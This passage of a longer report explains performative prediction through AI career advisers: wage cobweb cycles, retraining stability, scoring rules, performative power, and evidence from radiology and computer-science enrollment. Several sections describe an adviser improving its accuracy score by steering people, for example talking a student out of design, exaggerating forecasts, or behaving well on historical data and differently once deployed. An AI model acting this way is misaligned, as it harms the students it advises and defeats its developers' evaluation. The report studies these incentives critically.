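| 50% or slightly more, at random | About 500 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 990 | 0.01 |

The calibrated forecast has the largest error of any forecast the adviser could make. About half the students complete the course, and the forecast explains none of the variation between them. The extreme forecasts are far more accurate because they make the outcome itself more predictable, by causing nearly all students to drop out or nearly all to finish.

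Real students are unlikely to live up to a forecast so completely, and telling a badly prepared student that they are certain to pass won't make it true. Perdomo constructed the example to prove that calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast, not to estimate how often this happens. Even so, an adviser's developers can't rely on calibration alone. Perdomo points out that someone who looked only at the outcomes might think the forecast was very good and hadn't influenced them.

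Squared error isn't a sufficient guide either. It gives the same score to an adviser that discourages 990 of 1,000 students and to one that helps 990 of them finish. Perdomo argues that forecasters have to consider how they steer people and what they want to achieve, as well as how accurate their forecasts are.

The wage example involves a similar choice. When half of choosers follow the adviser, the forecast of $76,250 comes true but leaves a small glut. If the adviser published $70,000 instead, the average expectation would be $80,000, exactly 15,000 people a year would enter, and the wage would return to equilibrium after one training period. But the forecast would be $10,000 too low, and it would keep out about 1,500 followers a year who would have entered if they had known what the job would pay.

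## What happens when an adviser learns from outcomes it caused?

A company that runs an AI adviser will update it from time to time with new data on admissions, jobs and wages. If many people followed the adviser's earlier forecasts, the new data partly reflect its own advice. In the wage example with higher responsiveness, graduates would earn $68,000 after a forecast of $90,000, because so many people had believed the forecast. If the company then lowered the forecast to $68,000, fewer people would enter the field and wages would end up above $68,000, so the new forecast would also be wrong.

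Perdomo and colleagues built a mathematical framework for this problem. They write θ for a model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model has billions of them, but the simplest career adviser has only one, the wage it publishes. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people are using the model with those parameters, which in this example means the wages that graduates go on to earn. A *loss* measures how badly the model fits one observation, for example by squared error. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model's own use produces:

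performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

Standard machine learning assumes that the data would be the same whichever model the company released. Here, θ determines both the forecasts and the data the company will judge them by. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can therefore score well in two ways. It can *learn*, which means fitting current data better, or it can *steer*, which means changing the data to make them easier to fit.

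A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model the company could have released has a lower performative risk.

### Does retraining settle down?

Suppose the company fits a model to the latest data, releases it, waits for the data that result, and fits it again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

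ε < γ/β

The *sensitivity*, ε, is the most the data's distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. If every graduate's wage falls by $1.20 for each dollar added to the forecast, ε is 1.2.

The other two terms describe the loss. Its *strong convexity*, γ, is how sharply its slope changes as the parameters move away from the best fit. When γ is high, the data determine the parameters tightly. Its *smoothness*, β, limits how much that slope changes when the data change. When β is high, a small change in the data can shift the parameters a lot. Retraining settles if people react weakly enough that each refit makes a smaller correction than the one before.

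With squared error and a single published wage, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1. If everyone follows the adviser, each extra dollar in the forecast lowers the wage by bd dollars, where b is the slope of demand and d is responsiveness. So ε equals bd, and the condition becomes

bd < 1

A market with naive expectations settles under the same condition. The average of a set of wages is the prediction that minimizes squared error, so the retrained adviser publishes the latest graduates' average wage. Students who follow it go through the same cobweb cycle as if they had looked up the current wage themselves.

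When only some people follow the adviser, the result depends on what everyone else expects. If the others also expect today's wage to last, the adviser changes nothing. If they always expected the equilibrium wage of $80,000, ε would be the follower share times bd, and retraining would settle as long as fewer than about 83 percent of people followed.

The course with 100 places is a borderline case. Near its fixed point of 50 percent, raising the published chance by one point lowers the actual chance by one point, so ε is 1. That is why, after the adviser corrected its forecast from 80 percent to 31 percent, its next correction returned the forecast to 80 percent.

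Even when retraining converges, it may take too long to be useful. Each refit multiplies the remaining gap by at most εβ/γ. When d is 0.2, this factor is 0.8, and an adviser that starts $10,000 too high needs 11 refits to get within $1,000. A website that retrains daily could do this in 11 days, but an adviser that has to wait for students to finish a four-year course before each refit would take 44 years.

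Perdomo and colleagues also studied a more cautious method, *repeated gradient descent*, which moves the model only part of the way toward the best fit. In the wage example, this is the same as Nerlove's adaptive expectations, which can settle even if bd is above 1. The theorem's limit is stricter because it covers every kind of reaction. In this market, reactions are self-defeating, so the only danger is overcorrecting, and smaller steps prevent it. If a forecast were so self-fulfilling that each dollar added to it raised the wage by more than a dollar, smaller steps would only make it diverge more slowly.

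Another remedy is to penalize forecasts far from a chosen value, which increases γ. If the developer adds to the loss half the squared distance between the forecast and an assumed normal wage, retraining settles as long as bd is below 1.5. But the forecast it settles on will be accurate only if the assumed wage is roughly right. If that wage were $85,000 and d were 0.3, the adviser would end up publishing about $80,900 while graduates earned about $78,900, and further retraining would not remove the error.

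The original theorem doesn't cover most modern AI systems, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by treating the data as a response to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits career advice, since students react to the forecast they hear and don't see the model's parameters. People still have to react weakly enough, because standard convergence results require their sensitivity to forecasts to be small relative to the curvature of the loss, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026).

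### The most accurate adviser may exaggerate

In the wage example, the stable forecast and the optimal one are both $80,000. The two differ when a forecast can make the outcome easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same equations can describe whether students complete a course.

Suppose half the students are well prepared and half are poorly prepared. Without any forecast, 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would finish. The forecast is partly self-fulfilling: for every 10 points that it lies above or below 50 percent, the actual chance moves 3 points in the same direction. Three possible advisers then have these results:

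| Adviser | Forecast, well / poorly prepared | Students who finish | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before its release | 60% / 40% | 63% / 37% | 0.234 |
| Performatively stable | 64.3% / 35.7% | 64.3% / 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Performatively optimal | 75% / 25% | 67.5% / 32.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal adviser has the lowest squared error even though its forecasts are wrong by 7.5 points and the stable adviser's are exactly right. Its forecasts exaggerate the difference between the groups, which pushes their completion rates toward the extremes, where outcomes are easier to predict. This reduces the squared error by more than the false forecasts add to it. It also harms the poorly prepared students, fewer of whom finish than with either of the other advisers.

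Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart the two kinds of model can be. If L is the most that the loss can change when an observation moves by one unit, then

distance between stable and optimal parameters ≤ 2Lε/γ

An adviser that hardly anyone follows has an ε close to zero, so its stable and optimal models are nearly the same. A popular adviser has a larger ε, so the two models can be much further apart.

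A company can also check for stability much more easily than for optimality. It can check stability by refitting the model to the latest data and seeing whether the model changes, but it would have to release a different model to find out whether that one would have done better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to doubt them.

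### How accuracy can reward bad advice

An adviser can also improve its score by influencing which occupation people choose. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010) with two actions, which could just as well be two occupations. Imagine a student choosing between graphic design and archaeology. If she trains in design, she has a 50 percent chance of finding a job in the field, and if she trains in archaeology, 25 percent. She will choose the occupation with the higher forecast, and the developer will score the adviser on its forecast for that occupation:

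| Forecast, design / archaeology | She chooses | Her actual chance | Adviser's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% (honest) | Design | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% / 25% | Archaeology | 25% | 0.19 |

The adviser gets a better score by talking down design, which steers her into archaeology and cuts her chance of a job from 50 to 25 percent. The lower chance is easier to forecast, because a forecaster who expects failure will usually be right. She never trains as a designer, so nobody discovers that the design forecast was false. Only the archaeology forecast is tested, and it was honest, so the adviser's record looks excellent.

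Scoring an adviser on accuracy can also reward it for sending too many people to the same course. If 200 people apply for 100 places on a course, a correct forecast of a 50 percent chance of admission has an expected squared error of 0.25 per applicant. If 1,000 people apply, a correct forecast of 10 percent has an expected squared error of 0.09. An adviser that sent another 800 people to the course would therefore improve its score while increasing the number of rejected applicants from 100 to 900.

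Ordinary training on past records doesn't create this incentive, because forecasts can't change outcomes that have already happened. Hudson lists several other ways it could arise. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score. It might behave well on historical data, then act differently once its forecasts can influence the outcome. Competition between companies might also favor models that steer outcomes, even if nobody designed them to. A company could easily select for steering by accident if it released two versions of an adviser to different users and kept the one whose forecasts came true more often.

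### Can a better score remove the incentive?

Forecasters usually rely on *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected score to someone who reports their true beliefs. Squared error is one example. Another is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text. These rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether any scoring rule still rewards honesty when a forecast can change the outcome. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen after publishing it, which makes it a fixed point. They found that the forecast with the best score is generally not honest, even when people react weakly and only one fixed point exists. If reactions vary smoothly and at random,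 the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it is completely certain.

For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, the distortion equals the strength of the influence times the distance between the forecast and 50 percent. In the course example, each point of forecast moves the outcome by 0.3 points. The optimal adviser forecasts 75 percent, which is 25 points from 50, so it exaggerates by 0.3 times 25, or 7.5 points.

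Oesterheld and colleagues showed that when there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer wants. But the rule has to make accuracy count far more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose raising a forecast by one percentage point can change the outcome's probability by up to half a point, and the designer wants errors below about 0.7 points. By their formula, accuracy near two-thirds would then count about 360 times as much as accuracy near one-half. An AI model trained this way might forecast poorly near one-half because mistakes there would barely affect its score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a tight guarantee has a similar problem.

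With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest ones. When a forecast has only a small influence on the outcome, the error that remains possible grows at least in proportion to that influence. Career forecasts often have more than two outcomes, since a graduate may find a job in the field, take a different job, continue studying or be unemployed. A developer could combine these into "job in the field" and "anything else", but students would lose useful information.

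Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reactions. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities, which combines the errors in all five, averaged 0.10 and was greater than about 0.14 in a quarter of the cases. The researchers conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10 percent are common in such settings. Because the reactions were randomly generated, the figures don't predict a real adviser's errors, but they do suggest that the distortion isn't confined to a few contrived cases.

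Even a scoring rule that keeps forecasts honest can favor one honest forecast over another. In one example, the chance of a bank run depends on a newspaper's forecast, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each match the chance of a run that they produce. Under squared error, 10 and 90 percent score equally well on average, and both score better than 60, so the newspaper gains nothing by choosing 10 percent over 90, even though a run is much more likely at 90.

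One proposal is to change how the forecaster learns. If training treats the last outcome as fixed and adjusts only the forecast, it doesn't reward the forecaster for steering outcomes. Retraining works this way, and if it converges, it produces an honest forecast. For career advisers, however, optimizing for accuracy after release rewards manipulation, while plain retraining can reproduce the cobweb cycle.

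### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one steers the student toward a more predictable occupation, forecasting becomes easier for all of them, so none gains an advantage.

Suppose two advisers know the true chances in design and archaeology, and the student believes the more favorable forecast for each occupation. If one adviser says 20 percent for design and the other honestly says 50, she still chooses design. The dishonest adviser's expected squared error is then 0.34 and the honest one's is 0.25, so lying puts the dishonest adviser behind. If both said 20 percent, either could get ahead by switching to the truth. Hudson proved that the student chooses her best option in every equilibrium of this contest. Among scoring rules that treat all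 outcomes alike, only such zero-sum rules can achieve this.

In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models so that they could gain by influencing the choice. With ordinary scoring, they became better at predicting the outcomes of the chosen actions but worse at predicting the outcomes of all actions together, and the benefit to the person choosing soon stopped growing. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the person continued to benefit. When a model had already learned to steer the choice, zero-sum training removed that behavior faster than taking away the reward for it did.

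A developer could use this method without the help of rival companies, by having two versions of the same model compete during training. But the proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information and that one person is making the choice. If both versions share a mistake about careers in design, neither has an incentive to correct it. The forecasters would also have to predict a student's chances if she chose design, which depend on how many other students choose it. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for steering her, but it doesn't give the forecasters information about how many others are getting the same advice.

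### Measuring an adviser's power

How much a company can gain from steering depends on how many people it can influence, and how strongly. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in a group of people by changing its algorithm. To use the definition, an investigator has to specify the group, the changes the firm could make to its algorithm, the outcome, and a way to measure how much that outcome changes.

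For a college adviser, the group could be everyone applying in one province, and the outcome could be each applicant's first choice. The firm's possible changes would be different ways of ordering its recommendations. A power of 0.05 would mean that the firm could change the first choice of up to 5 percent of applicants by reordering them. The follower share, by contrast, is the share of people who act on the forecast the adviser actually gives.

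Because power is the largest possible effect, measuring the effect of any single change gives a minimum estimate of it. Hardt and colleagues apply this to a study of search advertising, which found that moving an ad from second to first place raised its clicks per display by 0.0048, a 21 percent increase over the second-place average of about 0.023. Similarly, if swapping the top two colleges on an adviser's list changed the first choice of 10 percent of its users, the adviser's power over them would be at least 0.1.

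To find the adviser's power over all applicants, an investigator would multiply this by the share of applicants who use it. If 40 percent do, the result is at least 0.04. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar calculation suggesting that Google could influence about 30 percent of the traffic to a rival shopping-comparison site. They note that a firm needs both a large market share and a strong effect on individual users to have much power.

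This method assumes that changing what one person sees doesn't affect anyone else. That is reasonable for clicks on ads, and perhaps for a student's first choice of college, but not for admissions or wages. A test that recommended an oversubscribed course to 20 more students might get several of them in, at the expense of other applicants. Recommending it to everyone still wouldn't get more than 100 students in. A test that small wouldn't noticeably change wages either, but giving the same advice to all the company's users might change them a great deal.

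Hardt and colleagues proved that the accuracy a firm can gain by steering is limited in proportion to its power, so a small adviser has little reason to do more than learn from current data. If many small firms compete, the market approaches a performatively stable point of the kind a single firm would reach by retraining. If the firms collude, they can steer as effectively as a monopoly. In one of their models, two competing firms with interchangeable services each have zero power, while a single firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, which is a main selling point of AI career advisers.

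Competition reduces each adviser's incentive to steer students, but not necessarily the advisers' combined effect. If ten companies each advise a tenth of the students and all publish the latest wage, as many students enter the field as if one company had advised everyone. And if the ten services use the same language model, they may resemble one large adviser more than ten small ones.

### Slow reactions

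The basic framework assumes that the data depend only on the current model and have fully adjusted to it before the model is retrained. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that this adjustment can take hours when drivers respond to a navigation app, but years when borrowers respond to a lending model.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) extended the framework to gradual reactions by letting the data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. They proved that retraining still converges if the combined reaction isn't too strong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model released so far. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that appeared. This standard concerns only the accuracy of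 the forecasts, so an adviser that correctly predicted every swing in a cobweb cycle could meet it while the swings continued.

In careers, the delay also makes frequent updates risky, because this year's wage reflects the forecast from four years ago. If the adviser in the wage example corrects half its error every year, the market settles only if bd is below about 1.4, compared with 3 if it makes that correction once every four years.

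One alternative is to collect more data between releases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof that this can produce a stable model in fewer releases, though it requires more data in total. This looks worthwhile for career advisers, since thousands of people may graduate each year but a new group responds to a new forecast only once every few years. The condition on sensitivity still applies.

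A developer with a good simulation of how people react could test many models without waiting for students to graduate. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for a company that has only real data when reactions are slow. They also know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a series of different models. Collecting one would be expensive and possibly unethical, and it would cover only the models somebody had released. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, tested retraining on real credit records but had to simulate the borrowers' reactions.

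Several advisers may also be learning from the same labor market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey describes a proof by Narang and colleagues that, under suitable conditions, competing models can converge to a stable point when they all retrain at once. The survey also covers work by Góis and colleagues on forecasters who lose people's trust when their forecasts are wrong. In the wage example, a large error could reduce the follower share. If the adviser still assumed the old share, that would introduce a new error into its next forecast.

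### Outcomes the adviser never sees

An adviser can learn what engineers earn only from people who became engineers. Suppose it wrongly believes that students with weak math grades do badly in engineering, and persuades most of them to study something else. The few who enroll anyway may be unusually determined or have family in the profession, so their results are weak evidence of how the others would have done. If nobody with weak grades enrolls, the adviser gets no evidence against its mistake.

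*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this problem for models that receive outcome data only for the people they accept, such as approved borrowers. It shows that retraining on these outcomes alone can distort the model and undermine the guarantee that it will converge. Data from people accepted under earlier models can reduce the uncertainty if the link between people's characteristics and their outcomes doesn't change too much from one model to the next. For a career that requires four years of training, the older records may come from a very different job market.

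The basic framework also assumes that the data change only in response to the model. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish such *endogenous* changes from *exogenous* ones, which would have happened anyway. Engineers' pay, for example, depends heavily on research budgets, as the slump of the early 1970s showed. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes a recent model by Lee and Zrnic that includes both kinds of change, but an adviser would still have to tell them apart. Suppose it forecasts a salary of $80,000 and graduates earn $70,000. If the wage fell because the government permanently cut research spending, the adviser should lower its forecast. If it fell because too many students followed the adviser's advice, a lower forecast could help cause the next shortage.

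## Can a forecast of decline make an occupation decline?

A gloomy forecast can raise pay by keeping people out of an occupation, as it did for the teamsters. A forecast of lower pay can be self-fulfilling only if demand for workers also falls, by enough to outweigh the shortage of workers.

Demand might fall if employers who can't find recruits automate the work or move it abroad. Colleges may also close courses that attract too few students. A closure makes a forecast of fewer workers come true, but it tends to raise pay, because it keeps people from training for the occupation even after wages recover. It lowers pay only if the lack of graduates leads employers to stop hiring for the occupation.

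### Two forecasts that both come true

Take the wage example with the higher responsiveness, and suppose everyone believes the adviser. The number of people who enter each year, in thousands, is

E = 15 + 0.3 × (forecast − 80)

Employers' demand is the same as before if at least 10,000 people enter. If fewer do, many employers automate or relocate the work, and the wage is $44,000 lower for any given number of entrants:

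w = 140 − 4E if E is 10 or more

w = 96 − 4E if E is below 10

| Forecast | Entrants a year | Wage that follows |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 15,000 | $80,000 |
| $70,000 | 12,000 | $92,000 |
| $64,000 | 10,200 | $99,200 |
| $60,000 | 9,000 | $60,000 |
| $50,000 | 6,000 | $72,000 |

Forecasts of $80,000 and $60,000 both come true. A forecast of $70,000 proves wrong because it makes workers scarce without driving employers away. Mild pessimism therefore raises pay in this market, but lowering the forecast from $64,000 to $60,000 is enough to bring about the predicted decline.

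This can happen only if the loss of demand is large. With 10,000 entrants, scarcity would push the wage up to $100,000, but entry falls that low only if people expect about $63,300. The loss of employers must therefore lower the wage by more than about $36,700 before any forecast of decline can come true. If the loss lowered the wage by $30,000, the only correct forecast would be $80,000.

An honest adviser can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy, because both are accurate. But with the $80,000 forecast, more people enter the occupation and each earns more. The harm from the lower forecast could also be permanent, because a company that has moved its work abroad may not bring it back when students return.

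So the adviser should publish a forecast of $80,000 if enough people will believe it. If too few do, those who trust it will earn less than they were told to expect. Suppose people who don't follow the adviser expect $60,000. Employers then stay only if at least one chooser in six follows the adviser. If half do, 12,000 people enter and earn $92,000. If only 10 percent do, 9,600 enter and earn $57,600, $22,400 less than the adviser forecast.

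An adviser that doesn't know the share of students who follow its forecast should describe both outcomes and explain that the wage depends on how many people train. This is less convenient than giving a single number, and the warning may itself put some students off, but a student who can't risk the bad outcome needs to know about it.

### Radiology after Hinton's warning

Radiology is a useful test of what a gloomy forecast does by itself, because demand for radiologists kept growing. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

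Some medical students took such warnings seriously. Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* describes a US survey in which one in six students said concerns about AI had kept them from making radiology their first choice. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology* reports that about half of nearly 500 British medical students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI. Students who had received some teaching about AI were more willing to consider the specialty.

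Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that the number of applicants to US diagnostic radiology programs still rose, from 1,897 in 2020 to 2,076 in 2025. Competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton's remark, and has followed no consistent trend since.

In *Premature Autopsy*, by contrast, the physician Robert Wachter links Hinton's warning to a loss of interest among students, and writes that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of radiology training places in 2020. This is hard to reconcile with Futela and colleagues' data, in which graduates with US medical degrees made up 56 percent of that year's applicants. In any case, a foreign graduate who takes a place still becomes a radiologist, so a change in who applies needn't change how many people train.

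Interest has fallen more recently. By a different count, from the company RT Medical (2026), 1,741 people applied for diagnostic radiology in 2026, 14 percent fewer than at the 2023 peak. But programs offered only 1,241 places, and 97.6 percent of them filled, so hundreds fewer people could have applied without necessarily reducing the number of radiologists in training. Training programs also did not follow Hinton's advice, and offered nearly 10 percent more places in 2026 than in 2022.

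Radiologists are nevertheless in short supply. The Radiological Society of North America attributes this to early retirements, a growing number of scans and a lack of federally funded training places (*As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*). Deena Mousa, a writer quoted in Inside Story, found that vacancy rates were at record highs in 2025, when radiology was the second-highest-paid medical specialty.

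Radiologists' average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. US consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so if the 48 percent isn't adjusted for inflation, the real increase was only about 9 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000.

Hinton's forecast failed mainly because hospitals needed more radiologists than he expected. By 2025, AI models still lost accuracy when hospitals used them on unfamiliar data, and radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. A self-defeating forecast would also produce high pay and unfilled jobs, but Hinton's could have caused the shortage only by reducing the number of people who trained, and there were more applicants than training places.

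A discouraging forecast could have more effect on *fellowships*, the extra subspecialty training that many radiologists do after their main program. In the 2026 match, which assigns doctors to these posts, there were 727 applicants for 912 places, and 208 places stayed empty, according to NRMP's *2026 Radiology MRS Report* (2026). Because there are fewer applicants than places, each person who decides not to apply can leave another place empty. But radiologists who can already get a well-paid job have a reason to skip the extra training, whatever they think of AI.

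### Students who change their plans

Students in many other fields report that AI has changed their plans. The polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education, surveyed 3,801 US college students in October 2025. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* reports that 47 percent had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their field of study because of AI, and 16 percent had changed it. The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, as Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* notes, so they may not be typical of all students.

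EAB found a somewhat smaller effect among more than 9,500 respondents to its 2026 survey of first-year students. U.S. News reports that about 10 percent of those who entered college in 2025 had already changed majors because they worried about AI and job security. When asked to pick words for how they felt about AI's effect on their careers, half chose "uncertain" and 13 percent chose "optimistic".

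These figures don't show which fields gained or lost students. In the Gallup survey, 25 percent of technology majors had changed their field because of AI. If Gallup grouped students by their current major, these students moved into technology or between technology subjects, and those who left technology are counted under other majors. Pam Royall, who worked on EAB's survey, told U.S. News that some students were moving toward data science and engineering while others were avoiding technology, business or creative work.

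Generative AI can attract some students to a field and deter about as many others, leaving enrollment almost unchanged. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 80 high school students said whether generative AI had influenced their decision to study computing. Eleven percent said it had made them more inclined, and 10 percent said less inclined. The sample is small, however, and US computing enrollment has since moved clearly in one direction.

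### The fall in computer science enrollment

The number of students in computer and information sciences at US four-year colleges fell by 8.1 percent in fall 2025, to about 606,100, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. Preliminary data for fall 2026 show a further drop of 12.4 percent, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Together, the two declines reduced enrollment by about a fifth. In fall 2026, computing enrollment also fell by 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and by 10.4 percent in graduate programs, while enrollment in health majors at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 percent.

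Some students moved to neighboring subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse counted nearly 80,000 students in data science and data analytics by fall 2025, and both subjects were growing. San Diego was the only University of California campus where the number of computer science majors did not decline in 2025, and the only one with a new AI major, according to Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*. Visa problems contributed to the losses in master's programs, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*.

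Economists at Goldman Sachs attribute much of the shift to AI. They used census data to find which jobs recent graduates of more than 180 majors had taken, then scored each major by how easily AI could automate those jobs. In 2025–26, students moved away from the highest-risk majors, a pattern that didn't exist before 2024–25. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei, who thinks students may be adjusting faster than usual because the threat from AI is so prominent.

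But students could have left computer science simply because its pay advantage over other degrees shrank. Wilkie-Rogers (2026), in *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark*, compared graduates of the same colleges using data from the workforce research firm Revelio Labs. In 2016, new computer science graduates earned about $19,000 more than mechanical engineers, but by 2024 the gap was less than $10,000. Majors whose pay advantage grew between 2020 and 2024 generally gained students, and those whose advantage shrank tended to lose them. The Goldman pattern could appear even if no student had heard a forecast about AI, because the pay advantage of some majors Goldman ranks as risky was already shrinking.

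The boom may have helped shrink that advantage. US colleges awarded about 56,000 computer science bachelor's degrees in 2014 and 122,000 in 2024. Like engineers who enrolled in earlier booms, many of these students now regret their choice, with nearly 30 percent of computer science majors in the class of 2026 saying they would have chosen a different major if they had known how things would turn out, according to CWU Career Services' *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026).

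Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found the same turning point in records of more than 50 million course sections. According to The Next Web, Light lists five possible causes, including a weaker market for junior developers, weaker preparation in mathematics and the growth of data science, but the data can't separate them. A forecast of decline might have persuaded some of these students to leave, but nobody has measured how many would have stayed without it.

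### Did AI weaken the job market?

If AI has reduced the demand for programmers, forecasts of decline were at least partly right, and students who chose another field were responding to a real change. But if demand fell for another reason, it may recover, and warnings about AI may be discouraging students from training for jobs that will exist when they graduate.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found evidence for another cause. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to claim benefits. In the occupations most exposed to AI, this risk began to rise in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and leveled off after the release. They also studied millions of LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated in 2021 or later were entering exposed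 jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this decline also began before ChatGPT's release.

The timing fits the rise in US interest rates that began in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues accounted for interest rates, exposure to AI had no significant additional effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release. Technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring, and a tax change that year made software developers more expensive to employ. The researchers don't claim to know which of these mattered most.

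Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose study Frank and colleagues discuss, found a less reassuring result in payroll records up to mid-2026. They estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, mostly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and allow for exposure to interest rates. Goldman's economists estimate that AI is eliminating about 11,000 US jobs a month.

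Frank and colleagues respond that Brynjolfsson's gap widened gradually instead of opening when ChatGPT appeared, and that it shrinks once researchers account for education. That is a good argument against dating AI's effects from one product launch, but it doesn't rule out a growing effect since then. Unemployment claims also miss many graduates who never found a first job, and Frank and colleagues' data end in October 2025, before the much more capable models of 2026. Other causes probably started the downturn, and AI has probably since made it harder for beginners to find work.

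Even so, Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks AI can do had slightly shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release. This is only a correlation, and it relies on course descriptions from 2017 or earlier. But if such courses still help graduates find work, students who avoid them because of forecasts about AI could be hurting their own prospects.

### Have colleges and employers given up?

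The gloomy forecast in the wage example comes true only because employers stop wanting the workers. Computing shows little sign of this so far. Colleges are adjusting slowly. In MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), faculty members said that departments had hired heavily around the 2023 peak and now had more instructors than they needed. Tenured professors are hard to move to other subjects, so a college gains less by closing a course quickly.

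Some colleges also had more students than they could teach. The computer science department at Williams College had turned large numbers of students away from its introductory courses for a decade. Its chair, Mark Hopkins, told MarketWatch that the decline was a welcome relief. As in radiology, when more people want to train than there are places, the first to drop out don't reduce the number who train.

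Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University in Salt Lake City, told MarketWatch that falling enrollment, along with renewed demand for technical workers, could eventually create a shortage of graduates and improve their job prospects. Reed has an interest in saying this because Neumont is a for-profit institution that specialized in computer science, but the basic cobweb model predicts the same thing.

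Recent data on demand are mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that starting salaries for computer science graduates are still rising. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, advertised software jobs in the US recovered between May 2025 and May 2026, but senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the net increase. Employers who want experienced developers will eventually need people who started as juniors, unless AI takes over the senior work as well.

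Frank and colleagues describe a randomized experiment that tested more directly whether forecasts make employers cut jobs. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more training instead. The experiment measured plans rather than actual hiring, and Davenport and Srinivasan's survey suggests that some companies have already cut staff in anticipation of AI. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that predicting automation is enough to make employers stop recruiting.

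The evidence for a self-fulfilling decline in computing is therefore weak. Students have changed their plans, and enrollment has fallen, but nobody has shown that employers automated or relocated work because they couldn't find graduates. There has been little time for that to happen. Wilkie-Rogers expects the number of computer science graduates to peak with the class of 2026. Most students who started a four-year degree in fall 2025 won't finish until 2029, so a poor job market before then can't be the result of students avoiding computing that fall.

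### Early-career mathematicians

In academic mathematics, the people who hire and fund researchers could make a forecast of decline come true much sooner. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, conducted in September and early October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

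The survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The researchers call it an informal temperature check. Almost all responses came before October 6, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 problems, and opinions may have changed since.

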